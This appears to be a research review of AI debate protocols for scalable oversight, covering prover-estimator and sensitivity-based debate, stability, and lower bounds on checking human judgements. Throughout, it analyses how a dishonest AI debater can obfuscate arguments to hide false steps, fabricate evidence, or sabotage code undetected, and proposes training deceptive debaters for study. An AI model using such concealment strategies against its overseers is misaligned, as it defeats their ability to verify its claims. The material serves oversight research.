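where E is the average over the questions in training and δ is a small number. A weather forecaster has this property against a gambler who can't make money by betting against the forecasts. The forecaster needn't know whether it will rain tomorrow, only as much as the gambler does.

The proof constructs such probabilities by using Alice's own challenges against her:

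1. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims as equally likely.
2. If some challenge available to Alice would gain her at least δ on average, he shifts his probabilities to make that challenge less profitable. For example, if she can profit by saying "too high" about code that handles dates, he lowers his estimates for such code.
3. He repeats this until no challenge gains as much as δ.

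These shifts are steps of online gradient descent, a standard method that improves a guess by repeatedly moving it in the direction that most reduces the current error. A known bound on the method's total error limits the number of steps to the order of 2^q/δ². With three subclaims and δ at 0.1, that is on the order of 800 steps. Bob can then estimate any claim by going through the list of corrections and asking what Alice would have done at each one.

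Alice's reward in a round depends on the gap between Bob's earlier probability and the answer his new ones produce. Replacing the answers drawn from his new probabilities with the true answers changes her expected reward by less than δ, because otherwise her challenge would be a test that told them apart. She also can't predict the direction of the gap between his earlier probability and the truth well enough to gain more than δ, because he chose that probability in the same way. She therefore gains less than 2δ in a round. Beyond these gains, she has only the initial reward. Bob's first estimate is also indistinguishable from the truth, so the randomly drawn answer matches Alice's about as often as she is right, and an Alice who always lies ends up with almost no reward.

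Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because checking whether a challenge is profitable requires the true answers, which may be infeasible to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and isn't much larger than Alice. Training has to find him another way, using the human answers at the ends of debates.

"Not much larger" also needs qualifying, because Bob's size grows with the square of 2^q. He has to keep track of every combination of answers. That factor is about 1,000 for five subclaims and about a trillion for twenty, so the theorem requires *q* to stay fixed and small as the questions get harder. δ must also be small compared with what an honest Alice would earn. Suppose a debate splits claims five times, with twelve subclaims per split and a first stake of 1/1,024. To keep a liar's total below a tenth of that stake, δ has to be about 1/113,000, and the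 bound then allows for about 50 trillion corrections. This is a worst case, and a trained model might estimate well with far less work, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

In the example with twelve subclaims, at least three subclaims had to be false to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion instead required all twelve to be true, Bob could say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His probability would then be 11/12, or about 91.7%, for each subclaim and zero for the main claim. Alice had said that his original 40% was too low, so she would lose 1/4 × 0.40 = 0.10 when it dropped to zero. In the last round she would gain only 0.083 by showing that one subclaim is true. She would finish 0.017 behind despite telling the truth throughout.

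Bob got away with a big lie about the main claim by telling twelve small ones. With 1,000 subclaims, he would have to be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point on each. Stability rules this out by limiting how far small errors in the subclaims can move the conclusion. Let *z** be the correct answers to the subclaims, *z* a set of answers that may contain errors, and *f* the rule that combines them. In the corrected theorem's terms, an argument is ρ-stable if, for any probability distribution over *z* and any ε,

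P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(f(z) ≠ f(z*)) ≤ ρε.

If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, no matter how the errors cluster. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* equates the smallest such ρ with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

For the rule that needs ten of twelve subclaims to be true, ρ is 4. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 12ε, so the chance of three or more is at most 12ε/3, or 4ε. If all twelve must be true, ρ is 12, because one wrong answer can change the result. When a large number of subclaims are put to a majority vote and two-thirds of them are true, ρ is also 4, because about a quarter of the true ones would have to flip to change the result.

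In the corrected protocol, *r* is 1/ρ, and this makes the honest side of the proof work. Let eₖ be Bob's error on the current claim in round *k*. Alice always picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth, so his error there is eₖ₋₁. By stability, his new estimates can put the current claim wrong by at most ρ times that amount. Alice therefore gains at least

rᵏ(eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁)

on average. Since *r* is 1/ρ, the amount subtracted in each round equals the amount added in the next one, and the last round, with a person's answer, pays e₀ in full. When the rounds are added up, everything cancels except e_d/ρᵈ, where e_d is Bob's error on the original question. However he distributes his lies, an honest Alice collects at least that much on average. If he doesn't lie about the original question, she collects the initial reward instead.

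The formula also shows how much instability reduces an honest Alice's reward. Five successive splits into twelve subclaims each produce about 250,000 possible end points. If ρ is 4, her reward is on the scale of 1/1,024. If ρ is 12, she can still come out ahead with steeper stakes, but her reward is only on the scale of 1/250,000. That is no better than an ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random, and a developer would have to run hundreds of thousands of debates to get a useful training signal.

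In the pull request example, stability means good test coverage. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but if Alice has enough tests that a few could be misleading without changing the conclusion, he would have to doubt most of them heavily to reject her code. Meta-analysts do a similar check when they drop one study at a time to see whether the overall result holds.

Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses. Irving explained why in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in a redundant form that always has plenty of independent evidence, which would make almost any argument formally stable. But this stability is useless if Alice can't answer the questions in the rewritten problem.

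### Stability from independent evidence

The 2025 version of the paper offered a way to make unstable arguments stable, based on John von Neumann's 1950s work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Wherever the argument relies on one human judgement, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. She does this at every level, so each vote corrects errors before they spread upwards.

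If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion holds only about 60% of the time. If five independent pieces of evidence support each subclaim, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of the five is wrong only about 0.12% of the time, and the conclusion holds almost 99% of the time. With von Neumann's method, however, the number of pieces of evidence needed for each original judgement multiplies with every level of the argument.

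The stability construction depends on the pieces of evidence being independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online post, describes what happens when they all share a hidden assumption, as five tests of a program might if they relied on the same faulty test data. If the assumption fails 5% of the time, and the pieces are otherwise correct, they are all wrong together 5% of the time. Each piece still has a 5% error rate, so checking any one of them reveals nothing unusual, but the majority is also wrong 5% of the time instead of 0.12%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking people more questions of the same kind can't establish independence, which requires knowing how the evidence was produced.

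The mistake in the 2025 paper also involved errors that occur together. The paper defined stability using only small changes to conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. But Bob can report that twelve subclaims are probably all true and that, if one is false, the rest are too. Each subclaim then has only a small overall chance of being false, while some of the conditional probabilities are completely wrong. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability, so it covers this kind of estimate.

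This correction makes majority votes less useful than they first appeared. In the example with ten subclaims, Bob can claim a 60% chance that one of the ten votes goes wrong, and that when it does, exactly three of its five pieces of evidence fail together. He then has to be wrong by only 3.6 percentage points on each piece, compared with 6 points on each subclaim without votes. By the corrected measure, ρ has risen from 10 to about 17. Independent evidence still gives a low ρ when a single vote settles the claim. But a chain of votes that must all come out right is as fragile as any other chain, because Bob doesn't have to describe the evidence as independent, even when it is.

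### Safe but not always useful

The protocol needs stability only for completeness. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still prevent her from being rewarded for a false claim, but he can also defeat a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many unstable ones exist, and training should lead her to use it.

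In the discussion under the post, Pfau thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly on learning that they threatened only completeness. Barnes had always seen the problem that way and gave the point less weight. Barnes also did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. In the debate about RSA-2048, the honest side relied on a proof in which every step has to be correct, and the stability condition excludes arguments of that kind. The theorem leaves open how many real questions have a stable argument.

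### An average over questions and a moving opponent

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. Suppose Bob assigns a probability of 95% to every claim of a certain kind, and 95% of them are true. He is badly wrong about one claim in twenty, but Alice can exploit this only if she knows which claims are false. A person who reads a single debate may therefore not learn who was right. The rewards favour honesty only over many debates, which is enough for training but less useful to someone who needs a verdict on one important question.

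Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. An honest Alice can earn her reward against any Bob, however much computing power he has. But the proof builds Bob's strategy from corrections made in response to one particular Alice's challenges, so he may need new corrections if she changes her strategy. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a similar schedule with small language models, and neither debater reliably improved. They did not test obfuscation, however, and don't think their result refutes the theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a successor protocol that removes both limits in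 theory, with a guarantee for each question and a strategy for Bob that works against any Alice.

The proof also takes the final human answer as correct, so biased judges are a separate problem.

### What Alice knows, Bob must know

The forum user Gurkenglas asked under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the caffeine debate, Alice might have invented the data for one trial, while Bob gives every trial a 99.9% chance of being genuine. Alice picks the fake trial, says his estimate is too high, and gains 0.999 when a person checks the records. This exposes her own lie, but the protocol rewards her for knowing more than Bob, so training would reinforce the false answer she began with.

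Irving replied that the paper assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, or learned shortcuts. It models these as functions that either debater can call, and in practice Alice and Bob would be the same model or similar ones. Gurkenglas could not find this reason in the paper. Irving conceded that the authors had not spelled it out, because they had taken it for granted for years that Alice and Bob have similar heuristics and computing power.

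Irving then explained that the assumption requires the two models to be similar, and that Bob should be able to see either Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't then be able to hide things from Bob. If she is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. Any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

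The proof uses this assumption at every step, since Bob arrives at his estimates by asking what Alice would do with each claim. A developer can easily start both debaters from the same model and show Bob everything Alice has read. Keeping them matched is harder, because they have different jobs and training may teach Alice things about her own arguments that Bob never learns.

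## Sensitivity-based debate and the limit on treating judges as black boxes

Prover-estimator debate works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) presents a protocol without that requirement. Bob works out how easily mistakes in Alice's subclaims could overturn her conclusion, instead of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. If mistakes could overturn it too easily, he shows this and wins. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

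### Object or sample

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a research paper in quantitative social science. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into 99 subclaims, one for each paper, and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending, or she loses at once.
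2. Bob uses the rule and her answers to calculate ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity. If ρ is above a limit that everyone knows in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice defends her answer to it by splitting it again.
4. After *d* levels, a person answers the question that is left. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

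Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, but there is no majority. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one. If Alice still calls two-thirds of the papers supportive as their number grows, this minimum chance approaches (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. ρ is the inverse of that limit, which is 4.

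Suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it. A single false answer would remove the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him instead point out that any one of the 50 could overturn the conclusion. This makes ρ equal to 50, and Alice loses if the limit is below 50, even if she was telling the truth. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because human judgements are imprecise and people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of them.

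### How Bob gets his probabilities

Fractional block sensitivity comes from the theory of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were reversed. When she says that 66 of 99 papers are supportive, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. To find ρ, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero and solves a linear program:

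maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

The largest possible total is ρ. Every linear program of this kind has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In the dual, the weights tᵢ belong to the subclaims instead of the blocks, and are again at least zero:

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The first program gives a liar a strategy for hiding her lies. If she picks a block with probability w_B/ρ and lies about everything in it, she always reaches the false conclusion, but each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. This is why the same ρ appears in the stability condition for prover-estimator debate. The dual gives Bob a strategy for finding the lies. If he picks subclaim *i* with probability tᵢ/ρ, then for any block that could overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing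 a subclaim in it.

The probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a finding holds if its dataset is genuine and at least two of three tests confirm the finding. Alice says that the dataset is genuine and that all three tests confirm the finding. One lie about the dataset would make her conclusion wrong, but it would take two lies about the tests. In the dual, the dataset has a weight of 1 and each test has a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob picks the dataset 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. This gives him a 40% chance of catching a lie about the dataset, and the same chance of catching one of two lies about the tests. If he picked all four claims with equal probability, he would catch a lie about the dataset only 25% of the time.

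The proof shows that a liar can be caught. If Alice's conclusion is false, some of her answers must be false. Correcting them would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, a person contradicts her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false, so it doesn't help Alice to put her error where neither of them can find it.

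### What five levels cost

A five-level debate with 99 subclaims at each split has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, possible end points. If ρ is 4 at every split, each debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing a false answer. For each kind of argument Alice uses, the last column of the table gives ρ⁵, the average number of debates needed to catch a liar who hides as well as possible.

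| Alice's argument at each split | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 99 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1.98 | about 30 |
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.88 | about 880 |
| Majority vote, 55 of 99 in favour | 6 | 9.17 | about 65,000 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | about 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

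When ρ is 4, a developer needs about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Alice answers 495 subclaims in each debate, or about 1.5 million in total. That is a lot of work for one question, but far less than checking 9.5 billion end points.

The last row is a conjunction, an argument that fails if any step is false. Each step is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ equals the number of steps *q*, and random sampling is no better than searching the whole tree. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 has this form because it holds only if no range of numbers contains a factor. Bob can therefore object to it and win, but he can object to the honest debater's proof on the same grounds.

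People don't have to judge every one of these debates, because Bob can predict the judge's verdict on each one and show the judge only a debate that Alice seems to have lost. The number of debates measures how much Bob has to search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can settle very hard questions by reading only a few bits, but their debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can search as much as he needs to.

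### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average, so a single verdict from the latter may be weak evidence. With the new protocol, a developer with one important question can repeat the debate until a false answer would almost certainly have been exposed.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly and keep ρ below the limit. Bob takes his probabilities from her answers and the agreed rule, so unlike the estimator, he doesn't have to adapt to her strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they haven't trained any debaters.

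Alice also gains nothing by knowing more than Bob. In the caffeine debate, if Alice had invented the data for one trial, she could beat the estimator by pointing to that trial. Here, Bob chooses the next subclaim after Alice has committed to all her answers, and the proof holds however much she knows or can compute.

Bob's calculation can also be much easier. The proof for prover-estimator debate allows him to be more than 10⁸⁹ times as large as Alice when there are 99 subclaims. In the new protocol, he only has to count the answers if the rule is a majority vote, though a complicated rule could still give him an enormous linear program, because there can be nearly 2^q sensitive blocks.

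The training signal is no larger than before. In a five-level debate with ρ at 4, a liar who hides well wins 1,023 times out of 1,024, while an honest debater wins every time. A developer who rewarded each debate separately would therefore reward the two almost equally. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem because its rewards also shrink in proportion to ρᵈ.

The class of questions the protocols can handle hasn't grown either. Both need an argument with a low ρ in which Alice knows the answer to every subclaim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding the flawed subclaim can be much harder than splitting the claim, so the debaters may be unable to answer the subclaims of an otherwise suitable argument.

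The new protocol's theorems also assume that the agreed rule always turns correct answers to the subclaims into the correct answer to the main claim, and that people can easily check this for each split. In the trials Barnes ran, dishonest debaters sometimes cheated at this step by making true claims that didn't support their conclusion.

### Why better rules alone won't help

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether the stability condition was necessary or only a weakness of their protocol. Li and colleagues prove that it is necessary if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it.

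Their proof gives the people checking Alice's argument every advantage. They see the whole tree of claims, and Bob is honest and works with the judge. Their only limit is that they can ask at most *m* questions about human judgement between them, and Bob's predictions of what a person would say count as questions. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any method of checking, there is another possible set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the method's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. A method that gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

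m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For 95% reliability with five levels and ρ at 4, that minimum is about 920 questions. The protocol needs about 3,070, so no other method could reduce the number of questions by much more than a factor of three.

The proof again relies on hiding a change where the checkers are unlikely to look. The sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. However the checkers divide their *m* questions among the end points, some set of end points could overturn the conclusion, yet the checkers have at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of looking at any of them. If the human answers change only there, the checkers will probably notice nothing.

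This depends on two assumptions. One is that each end point is a different question, because if 99 subclaims were all the same question, one answer would settle them all. The other is that human judgement is a black box, so we can't infer the answers to some questions from the answers to others.

The second assumption is too pessimistic for some arguments. In the RSA-2048 debate, arithmetic determines whether a range contains a factor, and a fast test shows that the number is composite without examining any range. The bound doesn't rule out shortcuts like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already suggested using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument, where every step matters, and debate for the parts that need human judgement.

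For those remaining parts, new rules about who speaks, who chooses the next claim or how the protocol rewards the debaters can't reduce the number of questions below ρᵈ. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to give up the black-box model to extend debate to more problems.

They also mention that a protocol might get round this by exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power, since Bob is limited too but can solve the same problems as she can. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed something similar in 2024, with Bob testing Alice on a planted problem, but they couldn't make it work. The case for studying judges is strong but not conclusive, because a better model of the debaters might also help.

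### What a theorist could assume about judges

Complexity theory shows how much a verifier can gain by not treating a computation as a black box. A single prover can convince a weak verifier of any PSPACE result if the verifier can see the whole computation. The verifier rewrites the logic as algebra, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then checks the algebra at random numbers other than the 0 and 1 that stand for false and true. This works because two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with human judgement, since it would require "read[ing] the code" behind it.

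Chen and colleagues faced a similar obstacle when they looked for weaker assumptions that would let a judge do without a second debater. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box, because some results depend on every one of the box's answers. One of the conditions Chen and colleagues chose is that the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. This condition doesn't avoid the new bound, because it is the special case of low ρ in which the judge is equally likely to check each answer.

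Their other condition, that the black box itself is a polynomial of limited degree, does overcome this limit. The prover encodes all her questions to the box as one polynomial, G, and all its answers as another, F. She commits to both cryptographically, so that she can't change them later, and proves that these answers lead to her result. The verifier then picks a random point *u*, queries the box at G(u) and checks that it returns F(u).

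One wrong answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial at almost every point. With a million questions, a box of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is below one in 10³⁰. For a conjunction of a million steps, ρ would be a million, but here a single question to the box is enough. The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

People don't fit this assumption, because a random point almost never corresponds to a question that anyone could understand. A formula can extend a database to such points, but nobody has a formula for a person's answers. Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step towards "learnable" black boxes, which a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

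An assumption like that would describe how a person's answers to different questions are related, whereas most debate experiments measure how often judges are right. The lower bound already assumes that the human answers are correct, so better evidence of judges' accuracy would not weaken it. Suppose instead that people judge a paper's soundness entirely by its research method, and that Alice's 99 papers use only five methods. Five questions would then settle all 99 subclaims, even if every one of them had to be true.

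Theorists could work out what follows from such a pattern, but they would need experiments to find out whether people's judgements follow it. They would also need to know how often it fails. If one of the 99 papers used a respectable method on invented data, five questions about methods would not reveal it, which would give Alice a new way to hide a lie.

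## Whether real arguments are stable enough for the new protocols

Prover-estimator debate and sensitivity-based debate both require the honest debater to have a stable argument (one with a low ρ). If most important questions have such arguments, theorists have largely dealt with obfuscation, and researchers can focus on judges and training. If few do, the new protocols will reject many of the honest arguments that developers want debate to reward.

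### What Barnes, Pfau and Irving disagree about

Barnes raised this in June 2025 in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The corrected July 2026 version kept the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

Pfau asked why Barnes wasn't more impressed, and whether the worry was that the Bob in the proof would need too much computation in practice. Barnes replied that the 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and didn't rule out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. The new protocol treats unstable arguments in much the same way, including the honest one about RSA-2048.

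Pfau still has a point, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove that a recursive debate can withstand obfuscation while still accepting some long arguments.

Since Irving agreed with Barnes, the dispute is mainly about how much the proof should change people's minds. Pfau also wanted researchers to study how often debaters can find stable arguments.

Training could help show whether real arguments are stable enough. An honest Alice with stable arguments can earn at least a known average reward, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether she reaches it. If she doesn't, she either has no stable arguments or hasn't learned to find them. A high reward is reassuring only if Bob is well trained, because a weak Bob also loses to a dishonest Alice.

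### Which arguments are stable

Thomas Kwa, another reader of the post, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. That was a fair reading of the 2025 definition, which required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, in exchange for smaller rewards, so it can handle short fragile arguments but not long ones.

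The table applies the formula for ρ to some typical arguments, treating each as a single split into subclaims.

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof with 1,000 steps | 1 wrong step | 1,000 |
| Physics derivation with 30 steps | 1 wrong step | 30 |
| Three such derivations, of which two must hold | 1 wrong step in each of two | 45 |
| 21 short physical checks, all favourable, decided by majority | 11 wrong checks | 1.9 |
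| New software feature with 200 good tests, of which 150 are enough | 51 misleading tests | 3.9 |
| Claim that none of 10,000 lines of code is malicious | 1 malicious line | 10,000 |
| Literature with 66 of 99 papers in favour | 17 wrong papers | 3.9 |
| Forecast that a bill needing 51 votes will get 70 | 20 wrong predictions | 3.5 |
| Forecast that the same bill will get exactly 51 | 1 wrong prediction | 51 |

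Mathematical proofs are fragile, but this matters less because a proof checker can verify a formal proof without a debate. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended.

A proof checker usually can't verify a physics derivation, because some of its steps are judgements about which effects to ignore. A ρ of 30 might be acceptable if the judge never made mistakes, since random checks would expose a false step about once in 30 debates. But suppose a derivation has 100 steps and the judge is wrong about 1% of them. An honest Alice then loses 1% of her debates, and a liar with one false step loses about 2%. Telling them apart would take around 800 debates, and even that wouldn't work if the judge always made the same mistake about the same step. If ρ were 4, the liar would lose at least 25% of the time.

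Adding derivations doesn't help. With three derivations of 30 steps each, a liar needs only two false steps among 90, so ρ rises from 30 to 45. The physicist does better with many short checks, such as a measurement, a comparison of units, or a special case with a known answer. Barnes made a similar point to Kwa, that stability and compactness trade off against each other and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying.

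Whether an argument about code is stable depends on the claim. Many tests can make a stable case that a feature works in ordinary use, but not that nobody has hidden a malicious line in the program, because one such line would make that claim false. A developer worried about sabotage by an AI agent cares most about the second claim.

Forecasts of a vote become fragile when the expected count is near the threshold, however good the evidence about each vote is. An honest forecaster who expects 51 votes could make a stable argument that the bill will get at least 41, with a ρ of 4.6, but no one could tell from that whether the bill will pass.

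The majority finding in a set of papers is stable when one side has a clear lead, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. A proof's conclusion is correct if every step is correct, but a judge could be right about all 99 papers and still reach a false conclusion because most of the field used a poor method. A developer can often lower ρ by accepting a looser rule for combining evidence, but then has to trust that the rule leads to correct conclusions.

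### Evidence that only looks independent

Most of the stable arguments in the table rely on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem on building stable arguments requires these pieces to be independent in a strict sense, with each almost certain to be right even when you already know the answers to all the others. Five software tests that share faulty data, for example, don't meet this standard.

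Wrongly treating evidence as independent is worse than having no stable argument, because even a debate that works perfectly can then reward the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that independence matters for safety when a developer relies on it to make an argument stable.

Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods remove errors caused by inattention but not misconceptions that people share. For example, if the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 15 people's answers reduces the error only about as much as averaging three independent answers, and averaging a thousand people's answers reduces it less than averaging four independent ones.

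Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent. Nobody seems to have tested this. A judge can probably recognise an overlap, such as two papers analysing the same survey, once someone points it out. Bob has a strong incentive to do so if he knows about it.

The harder case is an overlap that neither debater knows about. To show that her evidence is independent, Alice has to rule out every shared dataset, method and assumption, because a single one would prove her wrong. Her claim of independence is therefore fragile, and she needs it to show that her main argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention settling the question through a further debate about how the evidence fits together, but that debate could also be obfuscated.

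### Two ways the problem might be manageable

One of Barnes's reasons for hope is that obfuscated arguments may rarely cause trouble in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for anything they know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less optimistic about how often debaters will turn to obfuscation. They call it "a likely attractor state in some settings" because it emerged in human debates without anyone planning it.

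Barnes also gave a counterexample from Christiano. Suppose a model learns to translate between two languages by reading large amounts of text in each, without seeing a translation. It may be right about what a sentence means because that interpretation fits millions of other sentences. But it can't easily reduce this evidence to a few pieces for a judge who doesn't know one of the languages. Barnes thought such cases might be relatively rare. A false translation might also be hard to defend for long, because the liar would have to keep it consistent with everything else in the language.

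The other hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. The two sides in the RSA-2048 debate differ in this way. Mathematicians would probably notice a false lemma in the honest proof, because they have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a lemma is correct, but they have nothing similar for finding which range of numbers contains a factor. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand well.

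To look for the difference, an experimenter could plant an error in one step of each of several copies of Alice's argument and see whether Bob finds it. Suppose the original argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and Bob finds 95% of planted errors. If he finds nothing in the original, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 5%. If he finds only 10% of planted errors, finding nothing in the original lowers that chance only to about 47%.

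This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as Alice's own, and a dishonest Alice will look for harder ones. Brown-Cohen's 2024 protocol, in which Bob set Alice a problem with a secret answer, had a similar difficulty. The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* applies here too, so such a protocol would have to use more than answers to questions about human judgement.

Even a protocol like this would not draw out all of a model's knowledge. Barnes pointed out that a model may have knowledge it cannot support with any argument people could understand. Getting models to report such knowledge is a separate problem, called eliciting latent knowledge.

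### What researchers have measured

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often current models produce obfuscated arguments or can find stable ones. The closest is *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one model breaks its answer into subclaims and another challenges them. Answers whose subclaims survived without revision were 29 to 35 percentage points more likely to be correct than the others. A simpler signal, whether a model kept the same answer over repeated attempts, gave a gap of only about 4 points.

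A single model could also play both parts. When it had to raise at least one challenge, 84% of the answers it accepted with high confidence were correct, but without that requirement it accepted everything. These results are some evidence that an argument that survives a challenge is more likely to be sound. They don't show what would happen if the first model tried to hide an error, and a model that answers consistently doesn't necessarily have an argument that can survive a few mistakes.

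Pfau's textbook questions, which he called "proof advice" problems, would test for stable arguments more directly. For example, the question might be whether an analysis textbook uses the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to prove that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Many books do, while others use a different property of closed intervals. Both proofs are valid, but the experimenter can look up which one the book uses.

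The honest debater might argue that the book introduces sequences early, that it is for first-year students, or that the Bolzano–Weierstrass proof is shorter. All three arguments may depend on one guess about how the textbook's author likes to teach, so they may not be independent evidence. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which makes these problems a good test.

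### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would have to measure, on the same questions, how often honest debaters can find stable arguments and how often dishonest ones can hide a flaw. It could use perhaps 250 questions from physics, software, scientific literature and proof advice. The questions must have known answers. Debaters should nearly always know the answer, while judges working alone should do little better than chance. The questions must also cover several subjects, because software alone might make stable arguments look more common than they are.

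The debaters would be two copies of a current model with equal computing time. The experimenters should train the dishonest debater on the 2020 recipe, rewarding it for false arguments whose errors the other copy can't find, because a model that was only prompted to lie might lie badly. They should also train the honest debater to look for short, separate lines of evidence, since Barnes suspected that poor tactics had hurt the honest side in the human trials.

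To recognise obfuscation, the experimenters need to know where the errors are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) contains correct and flawed solutions to hard problems, with notes that mark the errors. Experts could plant further errors in correct arguments. The experimenters would then compare how often the honest debater finds the planted errors with how often it finds errors chosen by the dishonest debater. If it finds 90% of the planted errors and 10% of the chosen ones, while remaining sure that the conclusions are false, obfuscation is a real and common strategy. Experts would need much more time than the debaters to locate the chosen errors, and this work would probably be the most expensive part of the study.

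For each honest argument, the experimenters would calculate the sensitivity of the whole tree, which is ρᵈ if ρ is the same at all *d* levels. They could call an argument stable enough if this is below 1,000, because a developer could then afford the debates needed to catch a lie. They should also change one assumption at a time and count how many pieces of evidence fail together. Judges would see some of this evidence and say whether it was independent, which would answer Brown-Cohen and Irving's question.

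The judges should be people with relevant training and at least an hour for each debate, in line with the standard Barnes proposed. Weak models would be cheaper, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, warns that they may reason too poorly about the arguments and make the results very noisy. The experimenters should also record whether the winner identified the real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* points out that judges may do worse on harder questions because they are confused or because both debaters have started making dubious claims. Only the second cause gives debaters a reason to be dishonest.

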